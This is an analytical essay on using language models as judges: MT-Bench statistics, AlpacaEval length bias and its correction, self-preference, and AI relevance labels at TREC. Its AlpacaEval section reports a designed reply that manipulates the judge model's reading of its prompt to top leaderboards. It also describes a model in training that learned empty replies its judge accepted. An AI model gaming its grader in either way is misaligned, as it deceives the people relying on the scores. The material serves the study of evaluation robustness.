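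Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

To test for a bias towards length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. One padded answer explained transcription and translation, the two steps by which cells make proteins from DNA, and then explained both again. GPT-3.5's verdict described it as more detailed. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. GPT-4 still had some length bias, as the AlpacaEval leaderboard later showed.

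In the maths test, GPT-4 made 14 errors in 20 gradings. Giving it a reference solution cut that to 3, and prompting it to solve the problem itself before grading cut it to 6. In one problem, the chatbots had to count the whole numbers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One chatbot correctly answered 19. The other worked through the problem at length but miscounted and answered 20. GPT-4 reproduced the second chatbot's working, including the miscount, and declared it correct, even though it answered 19 when it was given the problem alone.

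In the main study, GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

### Recomputing the headline

The abstract reports "over 80% agreement", the same level as between people. That figure covers only votes in which neither side called a tie. Zheng and colleagues also published agreement rates with ties included, which are much lower. In the table, "turn" refers to the first question or its follow-up.

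| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa | Votes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn: GPT-4 and people | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 | 36% |
| First turn: two people | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 | 34% |
| First turn: Claude-v1 and people | 54% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.70 | 52% |
| Second turn: GPT-4 and people | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 | 35% |
| Second turn: two people | 67% | 0.51 | 82% | 0.64 | 33% |

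These kappas are approximate because they use the paper's own chance levels, one half without ties and one third with them, which assume that raters choose each verdict equally often. For GPT-4 on first turns with ties, kappa is (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49. Norman and colleagues' kappa of about 0.48 for MT-Bench is almost the same, which supports the suspicion that theirs included ties.

On first turns, excluding ties cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human rater both called a tie in only about a third of the 484 excluded comparisons. Pairs of human raters both called a tie in roughly 27 percent of their excluded comparisons, so GPT-4 wasn't unusually bad at recognising ties. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, but they often disagreed about whether there was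 a winner.

A more serious problem with the headline figure is that excluding ties can make a poor judge look as good as the best one available. Claude-v1 contradicted itself on most questions in the order test, yet without ties it agreed with people as often as GPT-4 did. The scoring rule counted those contradictions as ties, so excluding ties removed more than half of Claude-v1's comparisons, including the contradictory ones. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement rate was 12 points higher. In the Arena votes, counting ties also widened GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, from 87 versus 83 percent to 64 versus 54 percent.

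The claim that GPT-4 matched human agreement is better supported. On first turns, its rate of agreement with people was three or four percentage points higher than the rate between people. On second turns it was either three points higher or one point lower, depending on how ties are treated. But a judge can reach this level without being as good as a person, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The same effect helped translation metrics appear to outperform human annotators.

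Zheng and colleagues took GPT-4's higher figure as a sign that it sided with the majority. If so, GPT-4 should agree with the majority much more often than with individuals. On first turns with ties counted, it agreed with the majority 67 percent of the time and with individuals 66 percent. That doesn't refute their reading, because each comparison averaged only about 1.6 human votes, so the "majority" was often a single person.

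### Chatbots of similar quality

The average agreement rate also depends on which chatbots the researchers include. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement for each pair of chatbots, excluding ties. It was about 70 percent when people saw the two chatbots as nearly equal and rose to nearly 100 percent as the gap between them widened. Several lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, raised the study's average. Six chatbots of similar quality would have given an average closer to 70 percent.

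Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 55 percent of questions, and a judge agrees with them 70 percent of the time, whichever chatbot they prefer. The judge will prefer A on 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52 percent of questions, which reduces A's lead from ten points to four. With 80 questions, the standard error of a win rate is between five and six points, so the judge could easily rank B first by chance. More questions would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't correct the result if the judge also slightly preferred B's style.

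On the first leaderboard to include MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5 at 7.94 out of 10, Claude-v1 at 7.90 and the smaller Claude-instant at 7.85. Arena visitors ranked the three differently, with Claude-v1 at 1178, Claude-instant at 1156 and GPT-3.5 at 1130. Going by those ratings, visitors preferred Claude-v1 to GPT-3.5 about 57 percent of the time. MT-Bench scores correctly reflected large differences, such as GPT-4's lead over all three, but could not be relied on to choose among those models.

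LMSYS (2024) confirmed this weakness with 20 leading chatbots. MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arena's, but MT-Bench could separate only 22.6 percent of the pairs of chatbots with 95 percent confidence, compared with 85.8 percent for the Arena votes. Once LMSYS took this uncertainty into account, MT-Bench's agreement with the Arena was 26.1 percent. As with BLEU, the high rank correlation hid how poorly the benchmark distinguished between chatbots of similar quality.

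### Raters who changed their votes

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75 percent of cases, and in 34 percent they were willing to change their vote. In one case, a user had asked for headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with its ethical dilemmas. Only one set mentioned ethics, as noted in GPT-4's explanation, and the rater hadn't chosen it.

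The researchers suggest that GPT-4 can help people judge better, and in a case like that one it probably did. But they didn't show raters a contrary verdict from another person or a well-written argument for the worse answer. Without such a comparison, the 34 percent could reflect corrected mistakes, or raters deferring to a confident explanation on questions where they had no strong view.

The paper doesn't specify whether its agreement rates use the original votes or the revised ones. Revised votes would inflate the rates, but any inflation is probably small, because Arena visitors never saw GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with it almost as often (64 percent with ties, compared with 66).

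The finding is a reason not to show human raters the grader's opinion when comparing chatbots of similar quality. If people and GPT-4 disagree on 30 of 100 votes and raters switch to GPT-4's choice on 34 percent of those, about ten votes change. That could turn a 55–45 result into 45–55 if all ten move from the leading chatbot to the other. The human check would then repeat the grader's error and seem to confirm it.

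### What later papers repeated

In June 2023, LMSYS added MT-Bench scores to its public leaderboard for 28 models, most of which had not been in the validation study. In the announcement, LMSYS repeated the 80 percent figure and said LLM judges could approximate human preferences "if used carefully". For the leaderboard, GPT-4 graded single answers instead of making the pairwise comparisons behind the 80 percent figure. Single-answer grades agreed with people on 60 percent of first-turn comparisons with ties counted, for a kappa of about 0.40. Without ties, agreement was again 85 percent.

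Guanaco did much worse on the new questions. Its largest version had reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's questions, but it scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, or 81 percent of GPT-3.5's score. By August 2023, LMSYS had abandoned the old test and archived its code. In an accompanying notice, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-sys/vicuna-blog-eval*, it advised against using the test because the questions were fairly easy and the method did not address order bias.

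Other researchers kept using the Vicuna questions. In October 2023, *Democratizing LLMs* (2023) called GPT-4 "our oracle" and cited the 80 percent agreement as a result for those questions, although Zheng and colleagues had measured it on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues had found 52.7 percent agreement on the Vicuna questions, counting ties and without correcting for the order of the answers. In December, *VinaLLaMA* (2023) used a Vietnamese version with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatGPT got full marks in eight of the nine categories, so the test could hardly show that another chatbot was better.

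Researchers also used the MT-Bench result to justify AI grading in fields the study hadn't covered. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites it, among other studies, as a reason to have GPT-4 rate AI therapists for empathy, logical coherence and guidance. MT-Bench's eight categories include no questions on therapy. The team also hired two psychotherapists to evaluate the systems.

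### Newer judges

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 all date from 2023, so their error rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current judges. Today's leading models are far better at maths and would be unlikely to get a school problem wrong because the chatbot they were grading had miscounted. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so the study can no longer be repeated there with the original judge.

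Better tests have helped with close comparisons too. Arena-Hard, which LMSYS introduced in 2024 to replace MT-Bench, separated 87.4 percent of pairs among the same 20 chatbots, and its agreement with the Arena was 89.1 percent after allowing for margins of error. It uses about 1,000 graded answers per chatbot, compared with 160 for MT-Bench, so a better judge can't account for all of the improvement.

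Order bias persists in models newer than those of 2023, at least in small judges such as Qwen 3 8B, which Norman and colleagues tested in 2026. Agreement with MT-Bench's human votes also remains a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 21 judges they tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but was among the worst at checking facts or code.

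## AlpacaEval: a leaderboard graded by a model, and how it was gamed

Chatbot Arena can take weeks to collect enough votes on a new chatbot. AlpacaEval, which the AlpacaFarm team released in 2023, now scores a chatbot in under three minutes for less than $10, because a judge model replaces the human voters. By March 2024, its public leaderboard ranked more than 120 chatbots using a single model's judgments. The ranking was close to the Arena's, but it favoured long answers. Later that year, researchers got a higher score than any chatbot on the leaderboard by giving every question the same reply, which answered none of them.

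### How the ranking works

A chatbot answers 805 instructions from several public collections, including the Vicuna questions. For each instruction, the judge model compares the chatbot's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, presented in random order, and the results give the chatbot's win rate.

The first version of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and the older text-davinci-003 as the baseline. The baseline soon became too easy to beat, and GPT-4 itself won 95.3 percent of its comparisons. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the judge and the baseline. It also began to count the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, so an answer the judge prefers with 70 percent probability counts as 0.7 of a win.

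To validate the original judge, the team collected four human preferences on each of about 650 pairs of answers, from a pool of 16 crowd workers.

| Rater | Agreement with the human majority | Cost per 1,000 pairs | Time per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | $300 | 10 hours |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | 0 |

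GPT-4 did better than a single worker, but only seven points better than a rule that ignores the content of the answers. The team noticed that its crowd workers tended to favour long answers and lists over accurate ones. A judge with the same preference would agree with them more often, so this validation study couldn't show that the preference was a fault.

Most of GPT-4's disagreement with people was systematic, so asking it again hardly helped. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the human majority on 30.8 percent of pairs, and the most common of four verdicts still differed on 28.4 percent. GPT-4's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but that correlation covered only nine models, and the team warned against relying on it.

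### Longer answers, higher scores

The team had not corrected for length because people and GPT-4 seemed to favor longer answers about equally. When one answer was clearly longer, crowd workers chose it 64 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68 percent of the time. The leaderboard made this preference matter more, because developers could now raise their scores by making their chatbots wordier.

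Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model's win rate changed when the prompt asked for more or less detail. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 percent when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9 percent when it asked for concise answers. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7 to 24.4 percent, above the 15.8 percent that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored without such a request.

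The March 2024 leaderboard had some implausible results. A version of the open model Mistral, tuned by the company Snorkel, had a win rate of 34.9 percent, while Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, had 29.0 percent. The Snorkel model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and Claude's averaged 1,388. After a correction for length, Claude's win rate rose to 40.4 percent and the Snorkel model's fell to 30.0 percent.

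Open models trained on preferences fell the furthest in the rankings after the correction. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that such models had exploited AlpacaEval's bias. The drop doesn't show that their developers intended this. Reward models also often give longer answers higher scores, so a developer who trained a chatbot against one could make it wordy without ever looking at the leaderboard.

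### Length control

The correction estimates what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's recorded preferences:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

length = φ × tanh((chatbot's length − baseline's length) / s)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The model term is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term lets that advantage vary with the difficulty of the instruction. In the length term, φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities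 over the 805 instructions.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good and slightly worse than the baseline, each with a model term of −0.4. Let φ be 0.8 and ignore the instruction term. The first chatbot's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so its length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and its raw win rate is logistic(0.21), or 55 percent. The second chatbot's answers are always one standard deviation shorter, so its raw win rate is logistic(−1.01), or 27 percent. With the length term set to zero, both have a win rate of logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent.

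On real chatbots, the correction removed much, but not all, of the prompt's effect. Each table cell gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate, in percent.

| Chatbot | Asked to be concise | Ordinary prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

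Controlling for length raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, and length-controlled win rates became the default in March 2024. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues compared three ways of correcting for length and preferred this one partly because it matched the Arena best, so the gain may be smaller on new chatbots.

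One objection is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the regression removes the credit for useful detail along with the credit for padding. The closer match with Arena voters suggests that the judge had been giving too much credit for length, but it doesn't show that length should earn none.

The correction also created a loophole. A developer could cut a chatbot's worst answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute their losses to length. This raised the win rate of one set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a safeguard that lowered it to 12.2 percent.

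### Replies that answer nothing

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. Replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1 percent of comparisons. The researchers then designed a reply that interfered with how the judge model read its own prompt. It worked on three benchmarks, even though they had developed it without using the benchmarks' questions.

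| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best real entry by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 78.5% (57.5% among entries the organisers had checked) |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the result on AlpacaEval worse. The reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 percent.

The researchers tested two defenses, and both failed. The first was to keep the judge's real prompt secret and publish only reworded versions. The researchers developed a reply using the reworded prompts, and it still had a 92.1 percent win rate under the real prompt with a small Llama 3 model as the judge. The second was to filter out improbable text, but a filter loose enough to let all the baseline's answers through also let the reply through.

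Anyone who read the fixed reply would reject it, and there's no sign that a real entry used one. But the experiment shows that a chatbot could get a top score on these benchmarks without answering the questions, as long as nobody read its replies.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness by accident. They were training a model with a judge that had the correct answer to each problem and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it. The model's answers shrank to a few empty words, and the judge kept accepting them.

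The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten replies that had no content. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted such replies 66 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51 percent and GPT-4o 10 percent. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1 percent, though o1 reached 11 percent for one reply on another dataset. The best judges of 2025 were therefore much less vulnerable, but developers often train with cheaper ones.

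This time a repair worked. Zhao and colleagues took a dataset of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that had an opening sentence but no solution, all labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the empty replies, and its verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.90. However, the original 160,000 labels came from Qwen2.5 72B, which had itself accepted half of the empty replies. This kind of repair also covers only failures that someone has already noticed.

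### Whether judges favour themselves

AlpacaEval 2.0 has GPT-4 Turbo compare other chatbots' answers with its own. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers, the other chatbots' win rates are all too low. This bias makes the ranking wrong only if it lowers some chatbots' win rates more than others, for instance because they write less like GPT-4.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own. When the researchers put false names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the one labelled as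 theirs, but only on one of two datasets.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths, code and factual questions, whose answers a program can check. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97 percent of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

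That second figure may overstate the bias, because a judge that got a problem wrong will probably accept the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Judges were often almost as likely to choose the substitute. Across repeats of four earlier studies, this effect accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that those studies would have reported, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

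More of the bias remained on AlpacaEval's questions, especially in larger models. After the correction, Qwen2.5 showed no self-preference at 3 billion parameters, but 5 percentage points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. Gemma 2 9B still showed 23 points. These questions have no checkable answers, so Roytburg and colleagues used labels from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which three other models voted on which answer was better. If those three undervalue a style that Gemma writes in and favors, Gemma will appear to show self-preference even when it is right to choose its own answer.

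The same problem affects the largest recent comparison. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers out of 10. They treated answers with scores within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. They then showed each model its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders, and measured how often it chose its own. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

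Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no significant bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 percent of the time against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Models that were good at spotting a clearly better answer were no less biased.

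The "equal" pairs are less closely matched than the label implies. The two scoring models differed by more than a quarter of a point on about half of the answers. Three human experts, who grouped answers of similar quality, agreed with the method on 79.8 percent of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases.

The subtraction also removes less than Yang and colleagues say. They intend it to cancel a judge's general taste in style or length, but their baseline counts each pair of answers from other models twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. If LongCat writes long answers and prefers long answers from any model, it will still appear to favour itself. The figures for Qwen3 Thinking are also hard to reconcile, because its bias is 12 points overall but 34 to 54 points on each of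 the three kinds of task that make up most of the test.

For a leaderboard, the effect of self-preference matters more than its cause. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five chatbots and got the same ranking each time, which they took as a sign that self-preference was a minor problem. But the margins varied with the judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 8 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 15 when Claude was, and by 2 when Mistral was. If the two models had been closer, the choice of judge could have changed which one ranked higher.

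A judge may also favour chatbots that picked up its style in training, since many developers train on text from stronger models and one of those models may later serve as the judge. Li and colleagues called this "preference leakage" in 2025. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three forms: the model that wrote the training text can be the judge itself, an ancestor or descendant of the judge, or another member of its family. Outsiders can rarely check for it, because most companies don't disclose their training data. The AlpacaEval leaderboard carried a warning about models fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, although its developers thought the effect on win rates was small.

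### Harder questions and more judges

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an earlier GPT-4 as the baseline. It separates similar chatbots much better than MT-Bench does, but it still depends on one judge, and the fixed reply scored highly on it.

Its judge may also reward the wrong qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024) found that LLM judges' preferences didn't correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. AlpacaEval's developers had also noticed their judge favouring style over substance when they read its verdicts. Harder prompts don't fix this if the judge rewards a confident, well-organised answer without checking it.

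Using several judges addresses self-preference more directly. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On Arena-Hard's prompts, the jury's scores had a 0.92 correlation with Arena ratings, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 alone, and the jury cost less than a seventh as much. When GPT-4 judged alone, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena voters placed that version fourth.

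The jury's advantage over GPT-4 is smaller than the correlations make it look. Judging from the paper's rank correlations, the jury ordered 32 of the 36 possible pairs of nine chatbots the same way voters did, while GPT-4 matched voters on 30. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each did better than GPT-4 on their own, so part of the gain came from dropping GPT-4. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R, so they had an interest in showing that smaller models make good judges.

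Averaging a jury's scores cancels out preferences that its members don't share, but if all three models give long answers higher scores, the average will be higher too. Verga and colleagues didn't test their jury on replies designed to inflate its scores.

### A development tool

AlpacaEval's developers say they built it to help develop chatbots, not to decide which was best. Their documentation recommends it for people who need many quick evaluations, but says it shouldn't replace human evaluation in important decisions, such as whether to release a model. It also warns that the instructions given to the chatbots may be too simple to test advanced models, and that a win rate doesn't measure the harm a chatbot could do.

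The warnings were clear, and developers who advertised a win rate as proof of quality ignored them. But the team also published the ranking, invited anyone to submit a chatbot and offered to verify entries in the top five. Pointing to the warnings is a weak defence even when the benchmark is used only for development, because a developer who tries many versions of a chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting for whatever the judge overvalues. BLEU's defenders made a similar argument, and translation developers had the same problem.

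Researchers still used AlpacaEval in 2026, at least to study judges, as Yang and Roytburg did. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench's human votes for the same purpose. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, includes AlpacaEval as a ready-made test, according to its documentation page *alpaca eval*. The test's default judge is still the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and it doesn't support length control, so a developer who runs it gets the version of the score that rewards long answers.

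## Search engines: the dispute over AI relevance judgments

Search researchers have tested their systems against human labels since the 1960s. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (September 2024), Ian Soboroff urged them not to hand the labelling to a model. Soboroff works on the field's best-known evaluation at NIST, the US standards agency. Two months later, he co-authored a study that concluded a model could replace the human judges in that evaluation.

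### How search researchers build ground truth

A relevance judgment records whether a document is useful for a particular search. Researchers combine these judgments with a fixed set of documents and a set of search needs, called topics, to make a test collection. Anyone can then score a new search method on the collection without asking people to judge the documents again. Researchers may reuse a collection for years, so its mistakes can affect evaluations throughout that time.

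NIST has built test collections through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since 1992. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, explain that most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, who write topics and judge documents. Judging one of TREC's contests, or tracks, typically takes six people two to four weeks.

A recent collection holds 113.5 million passages, so nobody can read a whole collection for every topic. TREC instead uses pooling. Each team submits a run, which is its system's ranked list of results for every topic. NIST merges the top results from many runs into a pool, and an assessor reads only the pool. Every document outside it counts as irrelevant. In 1998 Justin Zobel tested this assumption by removing the relevant documents that only one run had found and rescoring that run. On one early collection the scores changed by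 0.5 percent on average and 3.5 percent at most. The assumption gets weaker as collections grow and pools cover a smaller share of them.

Assessors also disagree about relevance. But Ellen Voorhees of NIST showed in 1998 that changing the assessor hardly changed the ranking of systems. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.94, so they put about 97 percent of pairs of systems in the same order. TREC's labels are therefore much more dependable for comparing systems than for judging individual documents, and supporters of AI judgments rely on the same distinction.

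### The Bing study

Microsoft had long paid crowd workers to label results for its search engine, Bing, but these workers had to guess what somebody else wanted from a search. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how the company replaced most of that work. They collected feedback from people who had rated the results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. This gave them about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result, in about ten languages. They then looked for the model and prompt that best predicted these preferences.

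| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

Bing has used LLM labels, alongside those of expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. When engineers retrained parts of the search engine on the LLM labels, they got about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

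The ground truth here is unusually good because it comes from the people who wanted the results, so this study, unlike most validation studies, can show that a grader is more accurate than trained raters. However, Microsoft was measuring its own product in private experiments, and outsiders can't check the figures in the table.

Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 public labels from a 2004 TREC collection. Its kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt, while two groups of trained assessors in an older study had a kappa of 0.52. Asking the model to rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate five raters lowered it by 0.13. When the researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't tell from the wording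 which versions would do well. With a good prompt, the model can evidently agree with assessors as well as a second assessor would, but a team needs human labels to check whether its prompt is good enough.

Bing still collects those labels. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a team investigates any change in how often they disagree with the model. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors.

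### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Bing's model and prompts were private, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built *UMBRELA*, an open-source version of Bing's grader. It uses a publicly available OpenAI model to grade each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

NIST tested AI relevance judgments in a 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), which Soboroff co-wrote, covers the retrieval half, with 77 runs from 19 teams. Assessors judged 27 topics in the usual way. For 29 other topics, they saw only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected. For another 30, they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. UMBRELA also graded all the topics by itself.

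The table shows how well UMBRELA's rankings matched those from each human process. The researchers scored runs by nDCG@20, which is high when the most relevant passages come first among the top 20 results.

| Human process | Tau, averaging scores over topics | Tau, within single topics |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Assessors saw only passages UMBRELA accepted | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Assessors edited UMBRELA's grades | 0.87 | 0.72 |

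Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for ranking runs. They saw no obvious benefit in having people work alongside it, because the hybrid methods' rankings were no closer than UMBRELA's to those from fully manual judging.

The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Each human process covered different topics, so the researchers couldn't check whether editing had made UMBRELA's grades more accurate on the same passages. Edited grades may have shown higher agreement within topics only because assessors left the grades they were shown unchanged.

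UMBRELA graded single passages more generously than people did. Among the passages it called perfectly relevant, assessors agreed on 263 but marked 384 one grade lower. For a question about how Marius changed Rome, it gave full marks to a list of clues that described him without naming him, and the assessor marked the list irrelevant. Assessors also made errors, and one gave full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage when the question was about cancer rates "on the east coast". NIST couldn't afford a second assessor for each topic, so the study doesn't show whether people would have disagreed with each other less than they did with UMBRELA.

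The choice of measure also matters. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier tests on Brazilian Portuguese collections, in which model labels gave similar system rankings on three measures that reward placing relevant results early, but not on precision or recall in the top ten. Precision is the share of those ten results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear among them.

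### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff's objection starts from the claim that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because a search system and an assessor both predict which documents are relevant. In an evaluation, researchers treat the assessor's predictions as true and score the system's predictions against them. If an LLM were the best judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search engine unless it cost too much. His objection doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong today.

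The usual measures give the maximum score to any ranking that puts every document judged relevant ahead of all the others. A system loses points for departing from the relevance judgments, even where it is right and they are wrong.

Suppose someone searches for how to get red wine out of a carpet, and pages A, B and C would help. The judge model accepts A and B but rejects C, which explains how to lift claret from a rug. It also accepts D, a shop's page of wine-red carpets. Three search systems return three pages each.

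| System | Pages returned | Pages that help | Pages the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the judge model | A, B, D | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Better than the judge | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Poor | A, D, E | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The best system loses to the one that copies the judge's mistakes, and ties with a system that found one useful page.

Soboroff had already seen the best systems come out looking like the worst in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced TREC's judgments with documents drawn at random from the pools. Other researchers later explained that the random draws had favoured documents that many systems found, so the test measured popularity. The best systems got no credit for finding relevant documents that the others missed.

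Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments impose a ceiling too, and he calls "super-human" scores on benchmarks built from those judgments measurement error. He prefers the human ceiling because search systems are meant to extend human understanding, which makes human performance the goal. He also expects the judge model to be part of the systems under test.

The second reason seems to me the stronger one, because a ceiling alone needn't put systems in the wrong order.

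Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of helpful pages and 10 percent of unhelpful ones, and its mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes. A perfect system scores 90 percent. A system whose results are 80 percent helpful scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent, so the better system still scores higher. A worse system can outscore a better one only by repeating the judge's mistakes, and systems built on the judge's model are likely to do that. Human assessors make mistakes too, but a team can't build a TREC assessor into its search engine as it can the judge's model.

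Soboroff would allow some uses of LLMs. A model could label relevance if it had more information than the systems it was evaluating, for instance from training on human judgments for the same topics. It could also check for assessors' mistakes or supply rough training data.

### Circular evaluation

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the TREC 2024 data and found that the tau of 0.89 depended heavily on weak systems, as some of BLEU's high correlations did. Among the 20 runs that people ranked highest, tau was 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers who claim to beat the best existing system need those top runs to be judged correctly. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the comparison used 27 topics, and nobody knows how closely a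 second group of assessors would have agreed with the first.

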